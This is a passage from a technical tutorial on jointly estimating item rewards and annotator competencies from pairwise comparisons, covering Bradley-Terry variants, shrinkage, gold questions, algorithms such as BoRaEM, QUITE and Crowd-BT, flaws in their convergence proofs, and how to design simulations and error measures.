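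Marginal likelihood works even when each worker makes only one comparison, provided the assumed competency distribution f is correct. If competencies are uniform on [0, 1], a reward gap of 4 produces an average win rate of 83%. From this rate, the pooled Bradley-Terry fit estimates a gap of 1.59, while marginal likelihood recovers the true gap of 4. If half the workers are perfect and half are spammers, the same gap produces a win rate of 74%, and an analyst who wrongly assumes the uniform distribution estimates a gap of 2.3. This is closer to 4 than the pooled fit's 1.05, but adding more workers who each make one comparison won't correct the remaining error.

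It makes sense to average over whichever unknowns are numerous and poorly measured. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses a few language-model judges to rate many items, so it averages over the items' qualities and estimates the judges' parameters directly. The accuracy lost by estimating these parameters is proportional to 1 over the number of items. For five judges whose ratings have correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 with the true quality, the theory predicts that learned weights have a 50% chance of beating a plain average after 23 items, and a 90% chance after 53. The 23-item figure is similar to the 18 comparisons per worker at which estimated weights began to help for competencies uniform on [0, 1], although a rating can carry more information than a choice between two items.

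### Shrinking the competencies

A prior also improves the competency estimates themselves. If competencies have mean μ and variance τ², and the unshrunk estimate β̂_s has variance 2/n_s, the best linear estimate is

μ + w(β̂_s − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + 2/n_s).

For a crowd with mean 0.5 and the variance of a uniform distribution on [0, 1], which is 1/12, this gives:

| Comparisons | Error without shrinkage | Weight w | Error with shrinkage |
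|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 11% | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 33% | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 68% | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 89% | 0.09 |

With three comparisons, nearly all the improvement comes from guessing that the worker is average. Assigning everyone a competency of 0.5 would give an error of 0.29. Shrunken estimates are therefore a poor basis for dismissing someone, because a spammer receives an average estimate of 0.44 after three comparisons and 0.16 after 50.

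The centre of the prior determines how much weight a new worker's comparisons initially get. A normal prior centred at zero treats every new worker as a spammer at first. The pairwise version of AGORA can instead place a standard normal prior on log β_s, which starts each new worker at a competency of 1 and rules out negative values. Ahn also offers a penalty that keeps a nearly deterministic judge's estimated competency finite. The penalty doesn't grow with the data, so its effect disappears in large samples.

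### Reliability from triplets of workers

Competency can also be estimated without estimating the rewards. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, study yes-or-no labels, where each task has a hidden correct answer and worker k gives it with probability (1 + θ_k)/2. The reliability θ_k is 1 for a perfect worker, 0 for a spammer and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Score each task that workers i and j both answer as 1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. The average score is C_ij = θ_iθ_j, so three workers give

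θ_k² = C_ik C_jk / C_ij.

Suppose workers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of tasks, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. If each agreement scores +1 and each disagreement −1, the average scores are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so θ_1² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. If θ_1 is positive, worker 1 is right 90% of the time. This calculation doesn't require any known answers. The algorithm, triangular estimation, estimates each worker's reliability using the pair of other workers whose answers are most strongly correlated. It determines the signs by assuming that the reliabilities have a positive sum.

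Bonald and Combes also prove lower bounds on the number of tasks any method needs in the worst case. Ignoring less important factors, estimating all the reliabilities to within ε takes at least a constant times 1/(α²a⁴ε²) tasks, where α is the chance that a worker answers a given task and a describes how reliable the other workers are. Halving a multiplies this minimum by 16. A second bound, for recovering the signs of the reliabilities, grows as their sum approaches zero. Triangular estimation matches both bounds up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

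With comparisons, halving the error ε also takes four times the data, and estimation still requires an assumption about the signs. When the gaps d are small, the formula carries over too, with the average score of workers s and t being about β_sβ_t times the mean of d²/4. Triplets can therefore provide rough competency estimates before any rewards are fitted. At larger gaps, the average no longer factors this way, because competent workers all get the easy pairs right.

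The factor α² is a serious obstacle because it reflects how rarely two workers answer the same task. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and two workers who each compare 50 random pairs share about half a pair on average. The slope model needs neither this overlap nor a third worker, because the same items recur in different pairs and the fitted rewards connect those pairs. If pairs never share items, as when each pair of responses belongs to a different prompt, the rewards provide no such connection, and the analyst needs at least three informative workers who judge the same pairs, as in the setting of Bonald and Combes.

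### Gold questions

A gold question is a comparison whose answer the analyst already knows. It lets the analyst measure a worker without relying on the rest of the crowd, and it determines which sign the competencies should have. The analyst can also choose the reward gap between the two items. A gold pair with a gap of 4 is as informative as eight random comparisons for detecting spammers, but only as informative as 1.4 for measuring a worker with a competency of 1.

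Dismissing everyone who makes two or more mistakes on seven such questions would remove 94% of spammers and fewer than 1% of workers with a competency of 1. It would also remove 20% of workers with a competency of 0.5, whose answers still contain information.

Each gold question uses up an answer that a worker could have given on a pair whose correct answer is unknown. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, examines how many gold questions are enough when workers estimate quantities such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports their rule of thumb that, if gold questions are the only evidence about a worker's quality, their number should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. A worker who provides 50 labels would therefore answer about seven. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human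 Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends a few tens to a hundred in total, with certain answers and the same format and distribution as the other questions. These requirements conflict for comparisons if most of the real pairs are close in reward, because gold pairs with certain answers have wide reward gaps and will stand out. Workers may also recognise gold questions that come from a small pool and keep reappearing.

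Creating gold questions also costs money. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) notes that if error-prone workers supply the answers, each gold question needs several workers. If each worker is right 75% of the time, a majority of five is still wrong on 10% of questions, and a perfect worker would appear to get those wrong.

Shejole and colleagues call gold questions inefficient and costly, and estimate competencies without them. However, one of the two real datasets they test on, a collection of face-age comparisons, already excluded workers who had failed gold pairs with large age differences. This left fewer spammers for a competency model to detect.

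## Fitting rewards and competencies together

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the analyst already knew either the rewards or the competencies. A fitting algorithm has to estimate both from the same N records. In the slope model, it looks for the values that maximise the log-likelihood

ℓ(r, β) = Σ log σ(β_s(r_w − r_l)),

where each record contributes one term, w is the winner, l the loser and s the worker.

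### Why the likelihood can have several peaks

With the competencies fixed, ℓ is a concave function of the rewards, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The problem is then a Bradley-Terry fit in which each reward gap is multiplied by a known number. With the rewards fixed, the problem splits into M concave problems with one unknown each. Jin and colleagues prove concavity in both cases for any noise with a log-concave density, which includes the normal and Gumbel distributions.

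The log-likelihood is not jointly concave in the rewards and competencies. Suppose one worker prefers A to B three times out of four. The likelihood depends only on the product of the worker's competency and the reward gap between A and B, and it is highest when that product is log 3, or about 1.10. A competency of 1 with a gap of 1.10 achieves this, and so does a competency of −1 with a gap of −1.10. Halfway between these two solutions, the competency and the gap are both zero, so the model gives each answer a probability of one half. The log-likelihood there is −2.77, lower than the −2.25 at both solutions, which is impossible for a concave function.

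That dip comes only from the sign ambiguity, but the likelihood can also have peaks of different heights. This can happen, for example, when two workers each concentrate on a different pair.

| | A against B | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | A wins 73 of 100 | B wins 6 of 10 |
| Worker 2 | A wins 2 of 10 | B wins 73 of 100 |

One peak of the likelihood has two positive competencies and the ranking A, B, C, which fits worker 2's few answers about A and B badly. At the other peak, worker 2 is adversarial, B is the worst item, and the data are about 60 times as probable. An algorithm that starts with equal positive competencies nevertheless finds the lower peak. Every path from there to the higher peak passes through values that make the data at least 2,000 times less probable than they are at the lower peak, so an algorithm that only climbs stays at the lower peak.

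The flip and guessing models are harder still to fit, because their log-likelihood is concave in the workers' parameters but not in the rewards. The log-probability of a flipper's answer stays between log(1 − η) and log η however far apart the two items' rewards are, and a concave function that is bounded along a whole line must be constant. The objective in the reward step alone can therefore have several peaks.

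### Alternating gradient descent

Jin and colleagues fit the slope model by taking many small uphill steps. For each record, let e = 1 − σ(β_s(r_w − r_l)), the probability that the model gave to the answer the worker did not choose. The gradient then has a simple form:

- the winner's reward gets a push of β_s e, and the loser's reward a push of −β_s e;
- the worker's competency gets a push of e(r_w − r_l).

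A surprising answer has a large e and moves the estimates more than an expected one. The algorithm adds up the contributions from the answers, multiplies the totals by a small step size, recentres the rewards at zero and repeats for a set number of rounds. The reward and competency updates in each round both use the values from the previous round, even though the algorithm is called alternating gradient descent.

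Every reward starts at the same value and every competency at 1. All gaps between rewards are therefore zero in the first round, so the competencies do not change, and each reward changes in proportion to its item's wins minus its losses.

### Expectation-maximisation in BoRaEM

BoRaEM, the algorithm of Shejole and colleagues, needs no step size. It replaces the logistic likelihood with one that has an exact solution for each half of the problem. The replacement relies on an identity for a random variable ω with a Pólya-Gamma distribution:

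σ(x) = ½ e^(x/2) E[e^(−ωx²/2)].

If ω were known, the log-likelihood of a comparison would be x/2 − ωx²/2 plus a constant, which is a parabola in x = β_s(r_w − r_l). Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between computing the expected value of the unknown ω and maximising the resulting sum of parabolas. The expected value is

κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x), or 1/4 when x = 0.

Each parabola, suitably shifted, touches log σ(x) at the current value of x and at its negative, and lies below it everywhere else. Any change that raises the sum of the parabolas therefore raises the log-likelihood by at least as much.

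With the κ values fixed, an inner loop alternates between two exact updates. Writing d for the gap r_w − r_l, the competency of worker s becomes

β_s = ½ Σ d / Σ κd²,

summed over that worker's comparisons. The rewards solve the linear system H r = b with Σ r_i = 0. Here H is the Laplacian of the comparison graph with each comparison weighted by β_s²κ, and b_j is half the sum of β_s over item j's wins minus half the sum over its losses. The solution is unique if the comparisons with non-zero weight connect all the items.

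A dataset with six records illustrates one iteration. Worker 1 prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. Worker 2's preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to C, C to B and B to A. The competencies start at 0.8 and the rewards at zero, as in the published settings.

1. Every x is zero, so every κ is 1/4.
2. A has three wins and one loss, so b_A = ½ × 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 0.8. In the same way, b_B = 0 and b_C = −0.8.
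3. Each pair occurs twice with weight 0.8² × ¼ = 0.16. The first row of H is therefore 0.64, −0.32, −0.32. Since the rewards sum to zero, the equation for A reduces to 0.96 r_A = 0.8, and the rewards are 0.83, 0 and −0.83.
4. Worker 1's gaps are 0.83, 1.67 and 0.83, which sum to 3.33 and have squares that sum to 4.17. The new competency is ½ × 3.33 / (¼ × 4.17) = 1.6.
5. Worker 2's gaps are 1.67, −0.83 and −0.83, which sum to zero, so worker 2's competency is 0.

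Repeating the two updates changes nothing, so the inner loop is finished. The probability of the data has risen from 1/64 to about 1/14. The next iteration recomputes κ, which falls to 0.22 for worker 1's two narrow gaps and 0.16 for the wide one.

Without a prior, further iterations would never converge. Worker 1's answers don't contradict each other and worker 2's no longer count, so the likelihood keeps rising as worker 1's competency grows. BoRaEM's default prior on each competency, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, adds 1 to the denominator in step 4, which lowers the result from 1.6 to 0.82. A small ridge penalty on the rewards also keeps the linear system stable.

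An implementation with these starting values has to update the rewards first, as in the example. The published pseudocode updates the competencies first, but with all rewards at zero, this gives 0/0 without the prior and exactly 0 for every worker with it. Once every competency is 0, the rewards can never change.

After each outer iteration, BoRaEM rescales the rewards to a root mean square of 1 and adjusts the competencies to compensate. This leaves the likelihood unchanged but alters both penalties, so the penalised objective can get worse at this step. The proof that EM never decreases the likelihood covers the plain algorithm, not the version with priors and rescaling.

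### Least squares in QUITE

QUITE, by Nordio and colleagues, first estimates the reward gap for each pair and then combines the gaps into rewards. It assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of competencies in the crowd.

1. For each pair, compute the share of workers who prefer the first item. Convert this share into a gap by inverting the average of σ(βd) over the assumed competencies, and estimate the variance of the gap.
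2. Choose the rewards whose differences best match these gaps by least squares, weighting each gap by the inverse of its variance.
3. With those rewards fixed, find each worker's most probable competency, given the worker's answers and the prior.
4. Re-estimate each pair's gap using the new competencies, then return to step 2.

Suppose 15 of 20 workers prefer item i to item j, and competencies are uniform on [0, 1]. Step 1 gives a reward gap of 2.4 with a standard error of 1.4, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 1.1.

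QUITE doesn't depend on a guess at the competencies, because its first step uses only win shares and the prior. But it needs several workers to judge each pair. With only one, the win share is 0 or 1, and the corresponding gap is infinite unless the prior limits it. Nordio and colleagues' simulations used between 4 and 400 workers per pair.

Step 4 also has a statistical flaw. It uses the previous estimate of each gap as a prior for the new one, although both come from the same answers. Each iteration therefore counts those answers again.

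Nordio and colleagues prove that a simplified QUITE needs on the order of (K/ε²) log(K/δ) comparisons to correctly order every pair whose gap exceeds ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplified version stops after one pass through steps 1 and 2, weights all pairs equally, and never estimates worker competencies, so the theorem doesn't cover joint estimation.

### BBQ and Crowd-BT

BBQ also uses EM, but its hidden variable is whether a worker considered the items or guessed. For each recorded answer, Aczel and colleagues compute the probability that it was a considered one:

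γ = q_s σ(r_w − r_l) / (q_s σ(r_w − r_l) + (1 − q_s)/2).

For a worker who guesses half the time and two items whose rewards differ by 4, γ is 66% if the worker picks the better item. It is only 3% if they pick the worse one, because under the model that answer is almost certainly a guess.

Each worker's new q_s is the average of γ over their answers, adjusted by a beta prior. The classical Bradley-Terry iteration updates the rewards, with each comparison weighted by its γ. A gamma prior on e^(r_i) keeps the reward estimates finite. Both updates are explicit formulas, and no iteration lowers the posterior probability. As with any EM algorithm, this guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, which may be a local maximum below the global one.

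Crowd-BT alternates between two general-purpose optimisers. Chen and colleagues fit the rewards with L-BFGS, which approximates the curvature from successive gradients, and the truthfulness parameters with a Newton method that keeps each η_s between 0 and 1. Since the reward step is not concave, even an optimiser that converges at every step may reach only a local maximum.

To keep the rewards finite, Crowd-BT adds a virtual item with a fixed reward r_0. The virtual item wins once and loses once against every real item, and these imaginary results count with weight λ. With r_0 = 0, the added term for each item is

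λ[log σ(r_i) + log σ(−r_i)].

For small rewards, the virtual item's term is −λr_i²/4 plus a constant, the same as a ridge penalty of strength λ/2. For large rewards, its size grows only in proportion to |r_i|, so it shrinks extreme rewards less than a ridge penalty would. The virtual item also fixes the zero of the scale. Chen and colleagues found that fits with λ from 0.1 to 10 all worked better than a fit without worker parameters.

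Aczel and colleagues report that the Crowd-BT implementation they tested failed to converge with only one or two workers. They attribute this to gradient-based fitting, but the model is also hard to fit with so few workers. When the gaps between rewards are small, changing a single worker's truthfulness has nearly the same effect on the predicted comparisons as rescaling the rewards.

### Starting values, priors and stopping rules

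The starting competencies determine whether the algorithm returns a ranking or its reverse. Starting the competencies in the BoRaEM example at −0.8 instead of 0.8 would give rewards of −0.83, 0 and 0.83 and a competency of −1.6 for worker 1, with the same likelihood as the original solution. Positive starting values reflect the assumption that most workers do better than chance.

Shejole and colleagues report identical performance when all competencies start at β or at −β. The two runs are mirror images, so their performance can match only if something corrects the sign before the rankings are scored. Starting at exactly zero fails because it gives every comparison a weight of zero.

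Crowd-BT starts every worker at η = 1 and fits the rewards first, so its first step is a pooled fit. Gold questions are optional, although Shejole and colleagues describe the method as requiring them to initialise the workers. Chen and colleagues suggest gold questions only when there are many spammers and malicious workers, and then start each η_s at the worker's share of correct gold answers. They add that an analyst without an expert could treat a pair as gold if more than ten workers judged it and at least 90% agreed.

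They also prefer their uniform start to several random ones, because it uses the knowledge that most workers are good. But in the example with two peaks, starting worker 2 at −1 leads to the higher peak, which the uniform start alone can miss. It is therefore worth running a fit several times, with some workers' signs reversed, and keeping the result with the highest likelihood. When data are scarce, the highest peak may not match the true values, but a large difference between runs shows that the starting values matter.

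Priors need more care in the slope model than in the flip model. On real data, Jin and colleagues use Crowd-BT's virtual item to penalise the rewards in the slope model, but leave the competencies unpenalised. This objective has no finite optimum. Halving every reward and doubling every competency leaves the likelihood unchanged and reduces the penalty, so the objective approaches its best value only as the rewards go to zero and the competencies to infinity. The effect of the penalty then depends on when the algorithm stops. Penalising both sets of parameters, or fixing the scale by convention, solves the problem.

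The stopping rules also depend on the size of the dataset:

| Algorithm | Stops when |
|---|---|
| Alternating gradient descent | It has completed a set number of rounds |
| BoRaEM | The mean log-likelihood per comparison rises by less than 10⁻⁶ |
| QUITE | The relative change in the rewards, divided by K, falls below a threshold, or a maximum number of iterations is reached |

With 250,000 comparisons, BoRaEM's rule can stop the algorithm while the total log-likelihood is still rising by 0.25 per iteration. Moving one parameter a standard error from its best value lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.5, so if progress is slow, the remaining error could matter for a confidence interval. Shejole and colleagues found that rankings hardly changed with stricter tolerances, but rankings are less sensitive than rewards. QUITE's rule becomes looser as items are added. With 400 items and a threshold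 of 0.001, it would allow a 40% change in the rewards. Nordio and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by always running 30 iterations.

A more direct check is to compute the gradient after fitting. At a peak without penalties, the comparisons' contributions to the gradient sum to zero for each reward and each competency.

### The convergence theorem for gradient descent

Jin and colleagues state that, from a good start, their algorithm converges to the true rewards and competencies up to a statistical error. Suppose each worker makes n comparisons, so N = Mn. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − 1/K, the squared error summed over all items and all workers is at most

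R²ρ^T + ΛK² log(4MK²)/N.

R is the largest allowed distance between the starting values and the true values, ρ is a number below 1, and Λ depends on the ranges of the rewards and competencies. The first term is the optimiser's error, which shrinks by the same factor every round (linear convergence). The second term comes from the limited data. For the rewards, it matches the worst-case rate of K²/N, apart from the logarithm.

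The conditions are much stricter than the formula suggests. Let r_max be the largest true reward in absolute value, and β_min and β_max the smallest and largest competencies in absolute value. The theorem requires C = β_max r_max to be at least 1/2, and

r_max ≤ (√M ‖r‖/K) × (β_min/β_max) × e^(5C)/(32√2(1 + e^(5C))²),

where ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of squared rewards. Since ‖r‖ is at most √K r_max and the last factor is at most 0.00155, M must be more than 400,000 times K. Ranking 100 items would take about 42 million workers. For M and K of the same order, Jin and colleagues liken the condition to an assumption in earlier work that not too many rewards are close to zero, but that comparison leaves out the constant.

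The starting point must also lie within a distance R of the truth, where R is at most ‖r‖/2 and at most β_min/2. Because this distance combines the errors of all the workers, with 42 million workers the typical relative error in the starting competencies could be at most about 0.008%. The starting point that Jin and colleagues use in their experiments never meets this condition, because it sets all rewards equal, which puts them at least ‖r‖ from the true ones. Even if every condition held, ρ would be at least 0.9998, and halving the squared error would be guaranteed only after thousands of rounds.

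The stated rate is also impossible for the competencies. If the rewards have a root mean square of 1, each competency estimate has a variance of at least about 2/n, even with known rewards. The total over M workers is then at least about 2M/n, or 2M²/N. Ignoring the logarithm, the theorem gives a total of order K²/N, which is too small by a factor of about M²/K² when workers greatly outnumber items.

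The constant Λ does not make the result correct. With 100 items, half with a reward of 0.5 and half with −0.5, and 42 million workers who each have a competency of 1, Λ is about 7 million. The theorem's limit on the total squared error is then about 50,000/n, which is far below the information bound of about 420 million/n.

The discrepancy comes from a missing factor in the proof. The algorithm minimises a loss averaged over the M workers, so changing one worker's competency affects only 1/M of it. The proof omits this 1/M when it calculates how sharply the loss curves in each competency. With the factor restored, the slope model cannot satisfy the theorem's conditions for any number of workers.

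The algorithm recentres the rewards but never fixes their scale. Suppose it has unlimited data and starts with rewards that are too large by a tiny factor and competencies that are too small by the same factor. Every predicted probability is already correct, so the gradient is zero and the estimates don't change. They therefore can't converge to the true values, although the theorem requires them to.

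A version that fixes the scale might have a valid theorem, but it would need a new proof. The algorithm can still work well in practice. In simulations with 20 items and nine workers, Jin and colleagues saw the error fall at a steady rate before levelling off.

### The guarantee for BoRaEM

Plain EM never lowers the likelihood, and Shejole and colleagues use this to show that BoRaEM converges to a stationary point. In their main theorem, they also aim to show that each inner loop ends near the best solution for that loop.

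With the κ values fixed, the inner loop is a least-squares problem. Each parabola peaks at x = 1/(2κ), so the algorithm fits β_s(r_w − r_l) to that value for every comparison. Shejole and colleagues treat this as matrix sensing, which means recovering a matrix from a limited number of weighted sums of its entries. Here the matrix is X = βrᵀ, whose entries are the products β_s r_i. It has rank one because its rows are multiples of one another.

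Let 𝒜(X) be the list of scaled gaps that X gives for the N comparisons, X* a matrix that meets every target exactly, and X₁* the rank-one matrix closest to X*. The theorem states that every local minimum of the inner problem lies within

(1250/(3σ₁)) × ‖𝒜(X* − X₁*)‖

of the competencies and rewards that make up X₁*, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of X*, a measure of its size.

This does not bound the distance to the true parameters, because at the start every target is 2, whether the worker chose the better or the worse item, so X* reproduces the workers' mistakes along with their correct answers. The bound is also very loose. With 100 items and 500 workers, it excludes the useless all-zero solution only if ‖𝒜(X* − X₁*)‖ is less than about 6% of σ₁, and noisy choices are unlikely to come that close to rank one.

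The theorem also assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and all competencies between −1 and 1. Even a perfect worker would then choose the best item over the worst only 55% of the time. BoRaEM rescales the rewards to a root mean square of 1, which is outside this range.

Two of the other assumptions contradict each other. The first is that no worker's comparisons form a cycle, such as A with B, B with C and A with C. Without it, X* may not exist. In the worked example, worker 1's answers would require A to exceed B by 2, B to exceed C by 2, and A to exceed C by 2 as well. A graph without cycles on K items has at most K − 1 edges, so the assumption implies

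N ≤ M(K − 1).

The second assumption is the restricted isometry property, which says that ‖𝒜(X)‖² is within 0.5% of the sum of the squared entries of X, for every low-rank X with rows that sum to zero. A sampling lemma is meant to establish this with probability at least 1 − η when

N ≥ C (MK/δ²) log(2/η).

The published proof gives C = 10, but it omits a factor of one half from Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on the sum of independent random variables. Restoring that factor gives C = 16. The limited range of the rewards accounts for 0.33 of the permitted 0.5 percentage points, so δ can be at most 0.0017. For 100 items, 500 workers and a 5% chance of failure, the lemma then requires about a trillion comparisons, but the assumption about cycles allows at most 49,500.

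The conflict would remain even with a better constant. A matrix in which only one worker's row is non-zero has rank one, so the restricted isometry property must hold for it too. The non-zero eigenvalues of that worker's Laplacian must therefore be almost equal, which happens only if the worker compares every pair about equally often. With three or more items, those comparisons contain a cycle.

The proof of the lemma has a separate problem. It applies Bernstein's inequality to one matrix X chosen before the data are drawn, but the theorem needs the property to hold for all low-rank matrices at once, because the algorithm's solution depends on the data. Suppose a worker never compares item j, and let X be zero except in that worker's row, where it contrasts item j with the average of the others. Every comparison then gives a gap of zero, so ‖𝒜(X)‖ = 0 although X is not zero. A proof for all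 low-rank matrices would need to rule out every such case together, for example by checking a fine grid of matrices and bounding the error between grid points.

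## Designing a simulation that tests an estimator

Neither convergence theorem covers the algorithm that people actually run. The practical way to find its error is to run it on artificial data, for which the analyst has chosen the true rewards and competencies. A simulation has seven steps:

1. Draw a true reward for each item and a true competency for each worker.
2. Choose N pairs and assign each one to a worker.
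3. Compute the probability that the worker prefers the first item, and draw the answer with that probability.
4. Fit the model to the records alone.
5. Put the true values and the estimates on the same scale.
6. Measure how far apart they are.
7. Repeat with new random numbers and average the results.

### Drawing the rewards and the workers

The spread of the rewards determines how hard the comparisons are. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a worker with a competency of 1 picks the better of two random items 63% of the time. The figure rises to 73% for a standard deviation of 1 and 83% for 2. An analyst planning a real study can choose the spread that reproduces the rate at which workers agreed in a pilot.

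Shejole and colleagues draw competencies uniformly from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1 for a crowd without adversaries. The wider range makes half of the workers adversarial, which is a useful stress test but probably unlike most real crowds. In *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023) examined seven crowdsourced datasets of yes-or-no labels and found that most workers were fairly reliable, to a similar degree, and that exceptional experts played little part. A realistic simulated crowd would therefore have most competencies close together, plus a small share of spammers and a smaller share of adversarial workers.

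A simulation doesn't need to model a spammer who always clicks left separately from one who answers by coin toss if it places items on random sides and the fitted model ignores position. The two workers' answers then have the same distribution.

Competency error also depends on how the comparisons are divided among workers. Suppose 10 of 100 workers make half of the 5,000 comparisons. They make 250 each, and the other 90 make about 28 each. By the √(2/n) rule, the typical competency error is 0.09 for the busy workers and 0.27 for the rest, compared with 0.20 for everyone under equal workloads. A single average would hide this difference. If 2,000 comparisons are assigned at random to 500 workers, about nine workers get none, and the analyst has to leave them out of the competency score.

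### Choosing the pairs

Choosing pairs purely at random may leave the comparison graph disconnected. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* avoids this by starting with K − 1 comparisons that connect all K items, pairing each item after the first with a randomly chosen earlier one. The simulation then draws the remaining comparisons uniformly from all combinations of pair and judge.

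Estimates can be infinite even when the graph is connected. In the smallest of these simulations, five judges make 100 comparisons among ten items, or about 20 per judge. The logarithms of the competencies have a standard deviation of 1.5, so a judge one standard deviation above average has a competency of 4.5. Such a judge makes no mistakes on 20 random pairs about one time in six, and without a prior their fitted competency is then likely to be infinite. It is best to report how often this happens. Dropping those datasets would distort the average because they are the ones with unusually consistent judges.

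To test sparse graphs, a simulation can keep the number of comparisons, N, fixed and spread them over fewer pairs. With 100 items, the sparsest connected graph uses 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%. Varying N at the same time would mix the effect of sparsity with the effect of having less data.

### Fixed or redrawn truth, and the number of repeats

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* draws one set of true values for each combination of K and M and reuses it for every dataset. The error curve then shows the effect of N alone, but only for that draw. The draw makes a large difference when there are few workers. If competencies are uniform on [0, 1], the mean of β², which determines the accuracy of a weighted fit, typically varies from one draw to the next by 40% with five workers and by 4% with 500.

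Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, warn against judging a program by whether it recovers a single chosen set of true values, because a correct program sometimes misses by chance and a faulty one appears to succeed if it greatly overstates its uncertainty. Drawing new true values for each dataset is the better default for measuring average accuracy. To check how often a confidence interval for a particular item contains its true reward, the analyst needs many datasets simulated from the same true values.

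The average over R datasets has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the individual results divided by √R. For K items with normal errors, the standard deviation of one dataset's squared error is about √(2/(K − 1)) times the mean, which is 14% for 100 items and 47% for ten. Ten repeats, as Shejole and colleagues use, therefore give a standard error of about 4.5% of the mean for 100 items and 15% for ten. A hundred repeats reduce these figures to 1.4% and 5%.

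Comparing two estimators takes far fewer repeats if both fit the same datasets, because a dataset that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, estimating the mean difference in error to a given precision takes a tenth as many repeats as it would with separate datasets for each estimator.

### Measures of error

The squared error of the rewards in one dataset is

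(1/K) Σ (r̂_i − r_i)².

The other common measures consider only how the estimate orders pairs of items. If C pairs are in the right order and D are reversed, then

Kendall's tau = (C − D) / (K(K − 1)/2).

Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and about 0 for a random one. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, among pairs whose true rewards differ. Weighted accuracy counts each pair in proportion to its true gap:

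weighted accuracy = Σ |r_i − r_j| over the correctly ordered pairs / Σ |r_i − r_j| over all pairs.

The table scores four estimates of the same four rewards.

| | Rewards of items 1 to 4 | Squared error | Tau | Pair accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Estimate A | 1.4, −0.2, 0.2, −1.4 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 83% | 95% |
| Estimate B | 0.2, 1.4, −0.2, −1.4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 83% | 86% |
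| Estimate C | 1.7, −0.3, −0.6, −0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Estimate D | −2.8, −0.4, 0.4, 2.8 | 9.00 | −1 | 0% | 0% |

Estimate A reverses only items 2 and 3. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 and pair accuracy is 5/6. The true gaps add up to 8.8 and the reversed pair accounts for 0.4 of this, so weighted accuracy is 8.4/8.8. The mean squared error is (0.4² + 0.4²)/4 = 0.08.

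Estimate B also reverses one pair, so it has the same tau as A, but its squared error is nine times as large because the two items it swaps have true rewards that are far apart. Estimate C ranks every item correctly but has a larger squared error than A because it puts item 2 much too close to the bottom. Which estimate is best depends on how it will be used. Someone picking a winner would prefer A or C to B, and someone using the rewards to train another model would prefer A.

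When there are no ties, pair accuracy equals (1 + tau)/2, so reporting both adds nothing. This equation can fail when the estimate has ties. If an estimate gives every item the same reward, tau is 0, but pair accuracy is also 0, not 1/2, because the formula Shejole and colleagues use counts only pairs in the right order.

For competencies, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* uses the squared error of the logarithms:

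(1/M) Σ (log β̂_s − log β_s)².

Suppose two workers have competencies of 1.2 and 0.4, and the estimates are 0.9 and 0.6. The errors in the logarithms are −0.29 and 0.41, so the mean squared error is 0.12. This measure treats an estimate of double the true value the same as an estimate of half, but it exaggerates errors for workers who are nearly spammers. Estimating 0.01 for a worker whose competency is 0.05 adds 2.6 to the sum of squares, although both values describe someone who is practically guessing. The logarithm is undefined for zero or negative competencies, so the plain squared error (β̂_s − β_s)² is the natural replacement.

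### Errors that are only scale or sign

Estimate D has the worst score in the table, but it may be wrong only in scale and sign. Its rewards are the true ones multiplied by −2. If its competencies are the true ones divided by −2, then every predicted probability is exactly right, and dividing the rewards by −2 and multiplying the competencies by −2 reduces both errors to zero.

The analyst must correct the scale and sign without using the true values, for example by rescaling the rewards to a root mean square of 1 and choosing the sign that makes the competencies add up to a positive number. If the analyst instead chose whichever sign agreed better with the true ranking, an algorithm that returned the reverse of a good ranking half the time would get a high tau on every dataset, even though its users couldn't tell whether their ranking was reversed.

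Rescaling also affects what the squared error measures. If the true and estimated rewards both have a mean of 0 and a root mean square of 1, their mean squared error equals 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them, so it can't show whether the fitted gaps were too wide or too narrow. Comparing the predicted probabilities σ(β̂_s(r̂_i − r̂_j)) with the true ones tests this and needs no convention about scale or sign.

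Pooled fits need the same rescaling as the others. If log competencies are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average competency is 1.65 times the geometric mean. A pooled fit then makes small gaps about 65% too wide under the geometric-mean convention. Without rescaling, this counts as an error even if the relative sizes of the gaps are right.

### Varying items, workers and comparisons

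With N comparisons, K items and M workers, each item appears in 2N/K comparisons on average, and each worker makes N/M. Increasing N raises both, so varying N alone can't show which one matters. In one sweep by Shejole and colleagues, N rises from 2,000 to 100,000 with 100 items and 500 workers, which raises comparisons per item from 40 to 2,000 and comparisons per worker from 4 to 200.

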